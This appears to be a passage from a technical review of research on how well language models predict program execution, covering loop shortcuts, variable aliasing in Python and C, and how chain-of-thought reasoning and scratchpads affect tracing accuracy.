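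The 501 even-numbered passes therefore add 501 × 2 = 1,002, and the 501 odd-numbered passes add 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000 = 250,500, for a correct output of 251,502. A model can get this answer by working through about eight updates, extending the pattern and doing a little arithmetic, so a right answer isn't evidence that it tracked all 1,002 updates.

Asking for a value partway through doesn't prevent the shortcut. After 501 passes, the even-numbered passes have added 250 × 2 = 500 and the odd-numbered passes have added 0 + 2 + … + 500 = 62,750, so `total` is 63,250. The benchmark's questions cover this value and two others, but the other two are both copies of the variable called `ones` here, and they are always equal at the checkpoints.

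A wrong answer at this checkpoint can also mislead, because a model may track the variables perfectly and only stop one pass late. The inserted code counts the passes and stops at the start of pass 502, before the body runs again. A model that includes this pass would give a total of 63,252 and a value of 2 for `ones` instead of 500, and every value would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models may use formulas or recognise familiar algorithms, and that researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which method a model used. A random string of 1,002 zeros and ones would test tracking better, because the added values would depend on the order of the characters and no short formula would give the total. Comparing accuracy on this string and on the repeated 01 string of the same length would show how much the pattern helps.

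A model can state the rule behind a loop correctly and still predict the wrong output. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 difficult programs with long runs, three times in each condition. Half of the trials included a correct statement about the loop, such as a formula that links one pass to the next. When the model gave only the output, it got 26 of 36 answers right with the statement and 24 without it. When it also wrote an explanation, it got 24 right in both cases. Some explanations stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, in copying a number or in tracking a value. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the statement.

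### Nested loops and sorting in older models

Models were already taking shortcuts in loops in 2024. La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 70B and three weaker models on programs with up to nine loops nested inside one another. Nesting makes a run much longer without adding much code. If each loop runs ten times, three loops in a row make 30 passes, but three nested loops run the innermost code 1,000 times. The researchers kept the results between −1,024 and 1,024 so that large numbers wouldn't be the main difficulty.

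The three stronger models lost the most accuracy when loops were nested more than two levels deep. GPT-4 was clearly the best of them on these programs, although Llama 3 had done better on programs without nested loops. La Malfa and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4 often guessed the right result from the pattern of the code instead of following the deeper loops, so its lead here is poor evidence that it tracks variables better.

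They also tested programs with up to nine separate loops, each of which contributed one number to the result. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about as well with nine loops as with one. This doesn't contradict compounding, because the score gave partial credit for each correct number and didn't measure how often all nine were right.

The most obvious shortcut appeared with sorting programs. GPT-3.5 could give the right result for well-known sorting methods even with 40 numbers. On less common methods, it wrote out the expected steps but failed on short lists. For long inputs, it sometimes stopped following the program and just wrote the numbers in order, which La Malfa and colleagues call "lazy execution". Any correct sorting program returns the same list, so a correct output doesn't show whether the model tracked the variables or just sorted the numbers. A program that stops sorting one pass too early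 would reveal the difference, provided the list isn't already in order by then.

Chen and colleagues also cite CodeMind as evidence that models are unreliable on repeated execution, and models struggled with the loop questions in CodeSense too. The models tested are all old now. Newer results with high reasoning are much better, but right answers are still hard to interpret.

### Counting the decisions in a run

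Passes are only one measure of a run's length. Spiess and colleagues counted decisions, the points where a program checks something to determine what to do next. A loop adds one decision per pass, when it checks for another item. If its body contains an if-statement with two conditions, each pass has three decisions, so two passes have six.

They sorted the predictions of 14 models on CRUXEval's programs by this number, using both the published inputs and their altered versions:

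| Decisions in the run | Accuracy | Different programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 58.5% | 462 |
| 2–3 | 55.5% | 208 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 104 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 116 |
| 6–7 | 48.1% | 134 |
| 8–10 | 48.5% | 127 |
| 11–15 | 48.4% | 130 |
| 16–27 | 44.8% | 102 |
| 28–613 | 33.7% | 75 |

Accuracy fell early, stayed roughly level from 4 to 27 decisions, and dropped again on the longest runs. If the early losses had compounded, with every further decision lowering accuracy by the same proportion as the first few did, accuracy would have fallen to about 9% by the 28th decision. Pooling the models is probably one reason for the difference, because the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones keep the average up.

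Overall, the number of decisions in a run is only weakly related to whether the prediction is wrong. If we pick one wrong and one right prediction at random, the wrong one comes from the run with more decisions only about 56% of the time. The groups also contain different programs, and the 75 programs with the longest runs may be harder in other ways.

Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite relationship, with errors that tended to occur on runs with fewer decisions. But it got more than 99% of the inputs right, so this result is based on a few dozen errors. The result is good evidence that decisions didn't reduce Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on programs this short, but it gives little reason to think they improved it.

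### Is the loop itself the problem?

A model could fail on a loop because it has trouble with repetition in code or because it has trouble with the updates inside. *From Brewing to Resolution* separates the two by comparing loops with the same updates written out line by line. These two programs, slightly shortened and with renamed variables, both print 5:

```
# Loop
def run(times, x, y):
    for i in range(times):
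        x, y = y, x + 1
    return x
print(run(4, 3, 4))

# Written out
def run():
    x, y = 3, 4
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    return x
print(run())
```

The main experiments use direct prediction with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, and every answer is a single digit. At each of the model's 28 layers, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal numbers. They then copied those numbers into a prompt without the program and let the remaining layers produce an answer. They counted the answer as usable by the model if both methods gave the right digit at the same layer.

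| Type of program | Usable, final answer right | Usable, final answer wrong | Never usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on an unchanged value | 70.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Several steps of arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| Same updates written out | 28.0% | 26.7% | 45.3% |

The table doesn't support the abstract's description of models that can track variables but fail on "semantically equivalent loops". The programs on which the model did well only pass a value along without changing it, so they aren't equivalent to the loops. When the updates were the same, the model did better with the loop. Including right answers that never passed both internal tests, it got about 42% of the loops right and 34% of the written-out versions. Its main difficulty was evidently with changing values, not with the loop itself.

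The loop's advantage depends on the number of passes. The next table gives the share of programs with a usable answer and a correct final answer.

| Passes | Loop | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 24.9% | 11.8% |

With two passes, the written-out version was easier. Its accuracy then fell faster than it would have if every update had the same chance of success. Accuracy of 46.1% after two updates implies about 68% per update, which would leave 31% after three and 21% after four. The actual figures were 27.9% and 11.8%, so each extra update reduced accuracy by a larger proportion than the previous ones. This is plausible for direct prediction, where the model has to compute all the updates within the same 28 layers.

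The researchers traced part of the loop's advantage to the last layers. For loops that update two variables, the model's internal numbers were nearly the same in matched loop and written-out versions up to layer 21, after which the model began to favour the correct digit more strongly in the loop version. Copying the output of one component in layers 25 and 26 from the loop into the written-out version closed 82.6% of the gap in that preference but corrected only 18.6% of the wrong answers.

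In the example, the two versions also differ in where the starting values appear. The loop version has them in the last line, immediately before the model answers, while the written-out version has them near the top. This could account for some of the difference in accuracy. Putting the starting values in the same place in both versions would show whether it does.

In 31.1% of loops, the model had a usable answer but its final answer was wrong, which suggests that it often finds the right digit and then loses it. This share may be too high, because a digit can match by chance at one of 28 layers. Requiring a match at three consecutive layers removed about a quarter of the usable answers across all program types. The researchers also mixed the earlier internal numbers back in at a later layer. This corrected 45.8% of the tested loop answers that had gone wrong in this way, but it made about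 a third of the previously right answers wrong.

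## Do models notice when two names refer to the same object?

In the loop examples, every line that changed a variable also named it. With aliasing, a line can change the value of a variable it never mentions, so a model has to track which names refer to the same object. There is very little direct evidence on how well models do this.

### One program, three lists

```
1  a = [1, 2]
2  b = a
3  c = a[:]
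4  b.append(3)
5  a = a + [4]
```

Line 1 creates a list and makes `a` refer to it. Line 2 makes `b` refer to the same list, so `a` and `b` are aliases. In line 3, `a[:]` creates a new list with the same items, so `c` refers to a copy.

Line 4 mutates the list that `a` and `b` share by adding 3 to it, so the value of `a` changes too. Line 5 reassigns `a`. Python builds a new list from the shared list's items and the number 4, then makes `a` refer to the new list. `b` still refers to the shared list, which line 5 doesn't change.

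| After line | a | b | c | Names that share a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | – | – | none |
| 2 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | – | a and b |
| 3 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | a and b |
| 4 | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] | a and b |
| 5 | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] | none |

The University of Toronto course notes *Aliasing and “Mutation at a Distance”* warn that a line like line 4 doesn't show its effect on `a` by itself. The reader has to know that an earlier line created the alias. Small differences in notation also matter. If line 5 were `a += [4]`, Python would mutate the shared list, and `b` would also end as `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

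The program is a useful test because each likely mistake leads to a different final state:

| Mistake | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] |
| Treating line 2 as a copy | [1, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] |
| Treating line 3 as an alias | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Treating line 5 as a mutation | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2] |

The question has to cover all three variables, because a model asked only for b will answer correctly even if it makes either of the first two mistakes.

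Aliasing affects a program's values only if the object can change. Python never changes a number or a string in place, so two names for the same string behave like names for two equal strings. Most of the library functions behind CRUXEval are for strings, so much of that test probably doesn't measure whether models notice aliasing.

### What a table of values leaves out

After line 3, all three variables have the value [1, 2]. In Python, `a == c` is true because the values are equal, but `a is c` is false because the lists are different objects. For a and b, both comparisons are true. The effect of line 4 depends on which variables refer to the same list, but the columns for b and c are identical at that point, so a model that works from the values has to go back to lines 2 and 3 to find out.

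Execution traces often have the same gap. For example, *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) describes traces that record each object in Python's own text form, which shows a list's items but not which list it is.

Usually the code supplies the missing fact, but not always:

```
1  b = a if share else a[:]
2  share = None
3  b.append(3)
```

Line 1 makes b an alias of a if share is true and a copy of a otherwise. Line 2 then overwrites share. Suppose a model receives this code and the values after line 2, when a and b are both [1, 2]. To determine whether line 3 will change a, the model also needs either the earlier value of share or a record of which names refer to the same list.

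*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* describes a similar problem with loops. In one of its formats, the model is no longer given the full history of the run, and Python's record of local variables doesn't include a loop's position, so the paper adds the number of passes to the state. A trace could include shared objects in the same way, since Python's `id` function gives each existing object its own number.

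### Forty-nine questions about C pointers

The most direct test of aliasing is the pointer task in *CodeSense*. A pointer is a variable in C that holds a memory address, and two pointers are aliases if they hold the same one. The model gets a function from a real project, the function's input and the names of two pointers. It must answer yes or no when asked whether the two are aliases at a given line. The correct answers come from addresses that a debugging tool recorded while the function ran.

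Models did better on these questions than on whether a program takes a branch. The benchmark's developers suggest that models link lines such as `p = q` to the definition of aliasing in the prompt. They didn't test this explanation, but two lines of C would be enough to separate the pattern from real tracking:

```
p = q;
q = q->next;
```

The second line moves q to the next item in a chain, so the pointers are aliases after the first line but normally not after the second. A model that relies on `p = q` would say they are aliases both times.

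The comparison with branches is weak evidence, partly because the pointer questions are in C and the branch questions are in Python. There are also only 49 pointer questions, so the standard error is about 7 points for a score near 50%, and a model needs roughly 32 correct answers to be clearly better than guessing. The developers note that some open models scored below 50% on the yes-or-no tasks, but a score in the low 40s on the pointer questions would still be compatible with guessing.

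The task also doesn't test whether a model can track the effects of aliasing. A model may correctly answer that two pointers hold the same address but fail, a few lines later, to account for how a change through one affects the other. *CodeSense* has no aliasing questions for Python. Its Python traces contain values and types but not addresses, and it leaves aliasing in Python and Java to future work.

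### References against copies

In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025) came closer to the Python case. They asked chatbots whether different versions of a program always do the same thing, though not what the programs output.

They started with 11 short Python programs and wrote three altered versions of each that behave the same as the original. One adds unnecessary copies of variables, so that `n = n - 1` might become `tmp = n - 1` followed by `n = tmp`. Another replaces simple constants with calculations, and the third does both. They also wrote four buggy versions of each program. In January and February 2025, they tested seven chatbots on each program, using four prompts and ten fresh conversations per prompt. The prompts differed in whether they included the buggy versions and whether they explained what kinds of changes to expect. People read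 all 3,080 responses, which contained 15,400 verdicts.

The chatbots recognised 69.2% of the equivalent versions with added copies, 76.4% of those with added calculations and 49.4% of those with both. Laneve and colleagues observed more confusion when the programs used lists. They attribute this to a poor grasp of assignment, in which `B = A` creates an alias of a list instead of a second list. In their view, only Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek showed some ability to tell references from copies.

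No separate score supports that last remark. The closest figures cover all equivalent versions together, including many programs that don't involve aliasing. Claude recognised 79.1% of these versions and DeepSeek 76.9%, while the other five chatbots recognised between 43.7% and 64.3%.

The results for individual programs allow a better check. If confusion about references were the main problem, added copies would hurt predictions much more in programs with lists than in programs with numbers.

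| Program | Added copies | Added calculations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primality test (numbers) | 41.8% | 89.1% | 47.3 |
| Fibonacci (numbers) | 71.3% | 83.1% | 11.8 |
| Sieve of Eratosthenes (lists) | 15.3% | 47.2% | 31.9 |
| Bubble sort (lists) | 51.2% | 90.8% | 39.6 |
| Average of 4 arithmetic programs | 77.6% | 91.2% | 13.6 |
| Average of 5 list programs | 58.1% | 75.1% | 17.0 |

Added copies were harder than added calculations by 17.0 points in the list programs and 13.6 points in the arithmetic ones. That 3.4-point gap is small for so few programs. The largest difference was in the primality test, which works with numbers, so aliasing can't be the reason, and something else about the extra variables evidently made the programs harder for the chatbots.

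Results on the sieve, which finds prime numbers by removing multiples from a list, also count against the remark about Claude and DeepSeek. Claude recognised only 8.3% of the sieve versions with added copies and DeepSeek 18.6%, while ChatGPT, used through GitHub's Copilot, recognised 35.0%. Laneve and colleagues suggest that the chatbots struggled to tell copies from references in the sieve.

The chatbots also leaned towards answering "not equivalent". When the prompts didn't explain the changes, they rejected 93.5% of the buggy versions but accepted only 54.4% of the equivalent ones. A chatbot that tends to reject any unfamiliar line will reject a harmless copy without considering what the names refer to. The study therefore gives reason to suspect that chatbots have trouble with references, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

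### Three well-known Python traps

Some Python programs share data in ways that surprise even experienced programmers:

```
# A default list
def add(item, bag=[]):
    bag.append(item)
    return bag
add(1)
print(add(2))

# Repeated inner lists
grid = [[0, 0]] * 2
grid[0][0] = 5
print(grid)

# Functions created in a loop
fs = []
for i in range(3):
    fs.append(lambda: i)
print([f() for f in fs])
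```

The first part prints [1, 2], because Python creates the default list once and uses it for every call. The second prints [[5, 0], [5, 0]], because both rows of the grid are the same list. In the third, `lambda: i` creates a function that returns i. All three functions share one variable and look up its value only when they run. By then the loop has left it at 2, so the program prints [2, 2, 2]. This last case involves a shared variable rather than a shared object.

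The evidence on these traps comes instead from a debugging test. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), language models inserted bugs into working programs, guided by a list of example bug types that included all three traps. Other models then had to repair the programs with as few changes as possible.

A successful repair doesn't show that a model predicted what the faulty program would do. On the benchmark's 5,751 programs of this kind, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time, but its precision, the share of its edits that were necessary, was 39.7%. A model that rewrites most of a function may remove a shared default list without noticing that the list caused the fault. The results also combine all bug types, most of which don't involve shared data.

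Asking for the outputs of the three programs above wouldn't answer the question either, because the traps appear in many tutorials and a model may remember [2, 2, 2]. A better test would pair each trap with a harmless version. Changing `lambda: i` to `lambda i=i: i` stores the current value when Python creates each function, so the program prints [0, 1, 2]. Writing the grid as `[[0, 0] for _ in range(2)]` creates two separate rows. A model that gives the trap's answer for the harmless version has made the same kind of error as the models that Yang and colleagues found answering for the original program.

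### Errors in reasoning and memory bugs

Newer models' mistakes on ordinary programs offer only indirect evidence. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 427 programs with 12 inputs each. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%. Their nine main error categories include computation errors, indexing errors and skipped statements, but not aliasing.

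This could mean that reasoning models rarely lose track of shared objects, or that few of the programs depended on them, since the programs came from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, which weren't designed around aliasing. A missed change to an alias might also have been counted under a broader category. Similarly, *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* lists program state and data flow among its tasks, but not shared objects.

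Research on memory bugs in C deals with aliasing more explicitly. A use-after-free bug occurs when a program releases memory and then uses it again. If p and q point to the same place, `free(p)` also makes q unsafe to use, even though the call doesn't name q, much as `b.append(3)` changed a. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a function with such a bug and its fixed version. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 59% of the functions correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and called both functions vulnerable in 33% of the pairs.

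These failures can't all be alias errors, because the models saw only part of each project's code and sometimes made assumptions about functions that weren't shown. In one example, a model relied on an outdated comment that a function released some memory, when it didn't. Hu and colleagues' remedy is still relevant to value-only traces. They have the model list which pointers refer to the same memory before it follows the program's states, so that a checker can compare the list with the code.

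In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models also had trouble with memory when writing the formal descriptions needed by VeriFast, a tool for proving that programs are correct. Their errors were mainly in the tool's syntax and in reasoning about the heap, the memory where a program keeps its objects, and less often in general logic. A model that fails at this specialised notation can still correctly predict what a short program prints.

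There is also some encouraging evidence, but only from one case. *RepoAudit* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly named both things that a C function's returned pointer could refer to, and the conditions for each.

### A paired test of alias against copy

None of these studies tests whether a model can predict the resulting values when the same program is written once with an alias and once with a copy. It is therefore unknown how often current models make wrong predictions because they miss that two names refer to the same object, or whether such errors become more common as more lines separate the creation of an alias from the next mutation.

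A direct test could start with `a = [4, 7]` and combine two ways of creating b with two ways of changing it. The table shows the final value of a:

| | `b.append(9)` | `b = b + [9]` |
|---|---|---|
| `b = a` | [4, 7, 9] | [4, 7] |
| `b = a[:]` | [4, 7] | [4, 7] |

Only one of the four programs changes a. A model that ignores aliasing would answer [4, 7] every time and still score 75%, so average accuracy would be misleading. The main score should be the share of first-column pairs for which the model gets both versions right. A model that treats every assignment as a copy would score zero, and so would one that treats every copy as an alias. The second column would show whether a model confuses mutation with reassignment.

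Current models would probably solve programs this short. A useful test would add unrelated lines between the alias and the mutation, pass the list through a function, or place it inside another list. Both versions of a pair would need the same changes. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points.

The same pairs could show why a model fails. Researchers could give it the values after b is created, once on their own and once with a number identifying each list. If the numbers remove most errors, the model was failing to work out which names share an object. If the errors remain, the model is failing to apply the change to both names even when it is given the shared object's number.

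Real code could supply harder pairs. The software-testing tool mutmut makes small changes to programs, such as replacing `deepcopy(grid)` with `copy(grid)`. `deepcopy` copies the grid along with its rows, while `copy` creates a new outer list that still contains the original rows. Researchers could keep the programs in which this change alters the output and ask models to predict the output of both versions.

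## Does reasoning step by step before answering repair the errors?

Writing out the steps helps most when a model would otherwise have to update variables many times internally, because each update can start from a value already in the text. It helps much less when the model misunderstands a library function, because the model will write down the wrong value and continue from it.

### Why a model might need written steps

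Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that use a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model with 28 layers does 28 rounds of computation for its next token, whether the program makes two updates or two thousand. If the model answers directly with a single token, it has to work out all the updates within those rounds. In a chain of thought, the model passes through all its layers again for each new token and can look up every value it has already written.

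Some loops don't need the extra passes. A loop that adds up a list makes one update per number, but the order of the additions doesn't matter, so a network can add many of the numbers at the same time. In this loop, the order does matter:

```
items = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
for move in moves:
    if move == "a":
        items = items[1:] + items[:1]
    else:
        items = items[1:3] + items[:1] + items[3:]
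print(items)
```

Move "a" takes the first item to the end of the list, and any other move takes it to third place. The moves "ab" produce [3, 4, 2, 5, 1], while "ba" produces [3, 1, 4, 5, 2], so counting the a's and b's isn't enough to predict the final order. The list can only be in one of 60 orders, however long the loop runs. This makes the loop an automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states.

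### What transformers can compute in theory

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering. The table combines their results with an earlier one for direct answers; n is the input length.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
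|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes some automata |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every automaton |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results for automata and polynomial time come from constructions that show how a transformer could carry out these computations. To simulate an automaton, the transformer writes down the state after each input symbol, so it needs only the last state and the next symbol to find the new state. To simulate a general computer, it writes down what changes at each step and looks up the most recent change to a value in memory whenever it needs that value. A model that tracks a reassigned variable by reasoning step by step must similarly find the variable's latest value in the steps it has written.

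These results assume that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model look up earlier tokens) and a slightly modified version of a standard component that rescales the model's internal numbers. The claim that a transformer that answers directly can't handle every automaton relies on the standard but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a similar result by Li and colleagues for finite-precision models, in which writing out steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise require more and more layers.

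Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their constructions show only what a transformer can express. A suitable transformer exists for every automaton, but training may not find it. Input length is also a poor guide to how long a program runs. A loop over `range(10**9)` takes only a few characters to write but runs a billion times, too many for any realistic chain of thought to record.

### How many updates fit into one pass

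The theory doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in small transformers trained from scratch. Its hardest task resembles the loop above. The model receives a series of rearrangements of five items, each rearrangement drawn at random from 60 possibilities, and has to give the combined effect of the series.

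Models that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement made no errors, even with 128 rearrangements. He et al. then replaced the written results with meaningless filler before the model answered, and accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the rate expected from guessing among 60 answers. So the models needed the written values themselves, not just extra tokens.

Other models had to answer without writing anything, although during training they had received the correct running result at every position. The number of updates they could track depended on their depth:

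| Layers | Updates tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

On an easier task, where each update is like adding minutes on a clock, models that wrote no steps were fully accurate even at 128 updates. This fits the theory, since the order of additions doesn't matter. On a third task, a shortcut exists in theory, but the models didn't learn it and got only a quarter of the answers right.

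He and colleagues also trained models to write down only some of the running results, at regular intervals. These models did no better than guessing. The theory doesn't predict this failure when the gaps are short, because a four-layer model can track about 30 updates in one pass. More likely, training on partial results didn't teach the models the steps in between.

Large models did badly on the same task. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, a version in words, in which an object turns from one named orientation to another. The prompt listed the effect of each rotation on every orientation. With its full chain of thought, the model got 62% right after four rotations and 29% after eight. On longer sequences, no Qwen3 model got more than 7.5% right. Without a chain of thought, none got more than 3% right at any length.

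A small model tracked eight updates with only two layers, so a lack of layers can't explain why Qwen3-32B, which has far more, fails at four. The Qwen3 models also scored 3% or less without a chain of thought on the version where the order of updates doesn't matter. The mathematical limit therefore explains why no transformer can answer directly for loops of every length, but not why existing models fail on short ones. A model that hasn't been trained on a task may need to write out steps for problems much shorter than its layers could handle, and it can still make mistakes in those steps.

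### The first scratchpads for programs

Researchers tried written steps on programs before today's chatbots existed. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained a transformer with 137 billion parameters to write an execution trace in a scratchpad before giving a program's output. Suppose a function repeatedly doubles x while n counts down to zero. Part of a trace in their format would look like this:

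```
state: {"x": 5, "n": 2}
line:  n -= 1
state: {"x": 5, "n": 1}
line:  x *= 2
state: {"x": 10, "n": 1}
line:  while n > 0:
```

Nye and colleagues expected several benefits from having the model write out a trace. The model can use more computation on longer runs, and it doesn't have to hold every value internally. Writing a value as text also makes the model produce one exact number, which should stop small internal inaccuracies from building up. People can also read the trace and see where it goes wrong.

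Nye and colleagues began with 200 artificial programs made of small whole numbers, simple loops and if-statements. After training on 400 similar programs, the model got 20% right with direct prediction and 41.5% with a scratchpad. With only three worked examples in the prompt and no extra training, it got 11% and 26.5%. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because the model often failed to assign the result to the variable `output`. They accepted the value of another variable instead, and without this change the scratchpad score would have been close to zero.

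They then used MBPP, a collection of short programs written by people. They kept the 212 test problems whose traces fit into 512 tokens, the most the model could write. Each problem had three inputs, which they counted separately in the table.

| Training data | Method | Outputs right | Whole traces right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | Direct | 22.0% | – |
| 374 MBPP problems | Scratchpad | 24.6% | 6.7% |
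| MBPP and 17,000 generated programs | Direct | 12.3% | – |
| MBPP and 17,000 generated programs | Scratchpad | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| The same, plus two large collections | Scratchpad | 46.0% | 41.9% |

With little training data, the scratchpad hardly helped. It did worse than direct prediction when the model had to be right on all three inputs of a problem, solving 5.1% of the problems compared with 10.3%. The model first had to learn to write traces, and most of its traces contained errors. Almost three quarters of its right outputs came after a trace with an error in it. In the last row of the table, this share was only about 9%, so the written steps were a much better record of how the model reached its answers.

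The model that scored 46.0% used a scratchpad and was also trained on two extra collections, which contained about 9 million single-line examples and 670,000 traces. Nye and colleagues trained no direct model on these collections, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the scratchpad. The generated programs allow a fairer comparison, in which the scratchpad scored 35.5% and direct prediction scored 12.3%. Even the best direct score was only 22.0%.

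Traces also give a model more information during training, which could have helped it even if it wrote no steps when tested. To check this, Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of long addition, then retrained them to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so for addition, at least, the model had to write the steps when answering to benefit from them. Trace training also made the model in the last row of the table worse at writing code. It solved 54% of MBPP's code-writing tasks, compared with 62% before the training.

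### Chain of thought on CRUXEval

Later models could reason in writing without special training on traces, but the benefit varied by model. When Gu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on CRUXEval, GPT-4's score on the output task rose by 18.5 points. Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 also improved, but Code Llama 13B didn't. On the input task, GPT-4 gained less, rising from 67.1% to 74.8%, and GPT-3.5 gained nothing.

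The averages don't show losses on individual problems. GPT-3.5 and both Code Llama models got many problems right when answering directly but wrong with a chain of thought. GPT-4 did this on few problems. A weak model may guess an output correctly from the look of the code, but get it wrong when reasoning step by step because one of the steps is faulty.

Answers with a chain of thought also varied more between attempts than direct predictions did, with a wider gap between the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in five. Some of the errors are therefore slips that another attempt might avoid.

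GPT-4 still failed 54 output problems on all ten attempts. If those attempts also produced its overall score of 81.9%, these problems account for a little over a third of its wrong answers. For example, a scratchpad didn't help with the suffix and 6173 problems. Gu and colleagues thought that many of GPT-4's errors came from misstating something it could probably get right, and that such errors should be easier to fix than a wrong method, but they left this for others to test.

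### Reasoning models on real code

In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 500 problems. They classed half the problems as simple and half as complex, using nine measures such as how deeply the code is nested and how many outside library functions it calls. None of the problems they took from CRUXEval and other earlier tests was complex enough for the harder half.

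Each model ran with more and with less reasoning. For CWM, Meta's Code World Model, the version with less reasoning came from an earlier stage of training. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to work step by step and the worked example that showed how.

| Model | More reasoning | Less or no reasoning | No step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
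| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.0% | 54.8% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.4% | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| CWM | 51.8% | 36.5% | 42.0% |

For every model except CWM, more reasoning raised the output score by only 2.0 to 3.4 points, compared with gaps of 33 to 55 points in Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. The prompts probably explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues told the models to execute the program step by step even when reasoning was off, so the models could still write out the state in their answers. When the researchers removed that instruction, the reasoning models could still reason on their own. Neither experiment measures direct prediction, so the small gains don't mean that written steps are of little use.

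Liu and colleagues report that the step-by-step prompt adds 1.14 points on average, but this figure compares an average over five models with one over ten. Comparing each model with itself, with and without the prompt, gives a gain of 5.6 points on outputs and 1.5 on inputs. Most of the 5.6 points come from DeepSeek-V3.2 and CWM. Oddly, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 15 points without the prompt but only 2 with its reasoning switched off. A change in how it presented its answers could explain this better than an inability to follow code.

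Telling the models what form the answer should take mattered more than telling them to work step by step. The normal prompt included a template of the output with the values left blank. Removing the template lowered the five models' average score on the complex problems from 39.0% to 23.6%, while removing the step-by-step instruction lowered it to 35.3%. Real programs often return large objects with many fields, and a model can follow the code correctly and still leave out a field.

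More reasoning seems to have helped more on questions about values inside loops. On 200 such problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31.5% to 40.0%, and GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gained 4.5 to 5 points. We would expect this if written steps mainly help with tracking, though 200 problems are too few to be sure. Gemini 3 Pro still got at least one loop value wrong in 60% of the problems.

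In 129 cases, a model was right with less reasoning and wrong with more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overthought these problems. But these cases make up less than 3% of about 5,000 comparisons, and each model answered only once per setting, so random variation could account for many of them.

### What went wrong in the written steps

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into five broad categories:

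- conditional statements, for code with many branches or compound conditions
- recursions, which despite the name also cover nested loops
- structural dependencies, for compact constructs such as list comprehensions
- call dependencies, for code that relies on other functions, classes or libraries
- types, for code with many variables or complex objects

Programs with unusually many conditional statements accounted for 921 failures at predicting inputs and 811 at predicting outputs, about 35% of all failures on each task. Failures are categorized by features of the code, so a failure counts in this category even if the model handled every condition correctly and then made an error in a loop. The same failure can also appear in several categories. The 35% is therefore not the share of errors made in evaluating conditions, and the counts don't show how often a model lost track of a variable.

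Liu and colleagues read a sample of 400 chains of thought to find the actual mistakes, and divided the categories into 18 subcategories, including "variable tracking overload". Their examples are more informative than the counts.

In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had to trace a function from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One argument was nan, a special value meaning "not a number". The function's first condition checks for nan, so the function returns nan immediately. Gemini 3 Pro treated nan as a finite number, skipped the part of the condition that names nan, and continued through the function, predicting None instead. No variable had changed before this mistake, so better notes about the variables wouldn't have helped.

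Claude Haiku 4.5 made a real tracking error in another SymPy function. Reduced to the relevant lines, the code does this:

```
A = [-1]
for j in range(2, 3):
    J = A[j - 1:]
```

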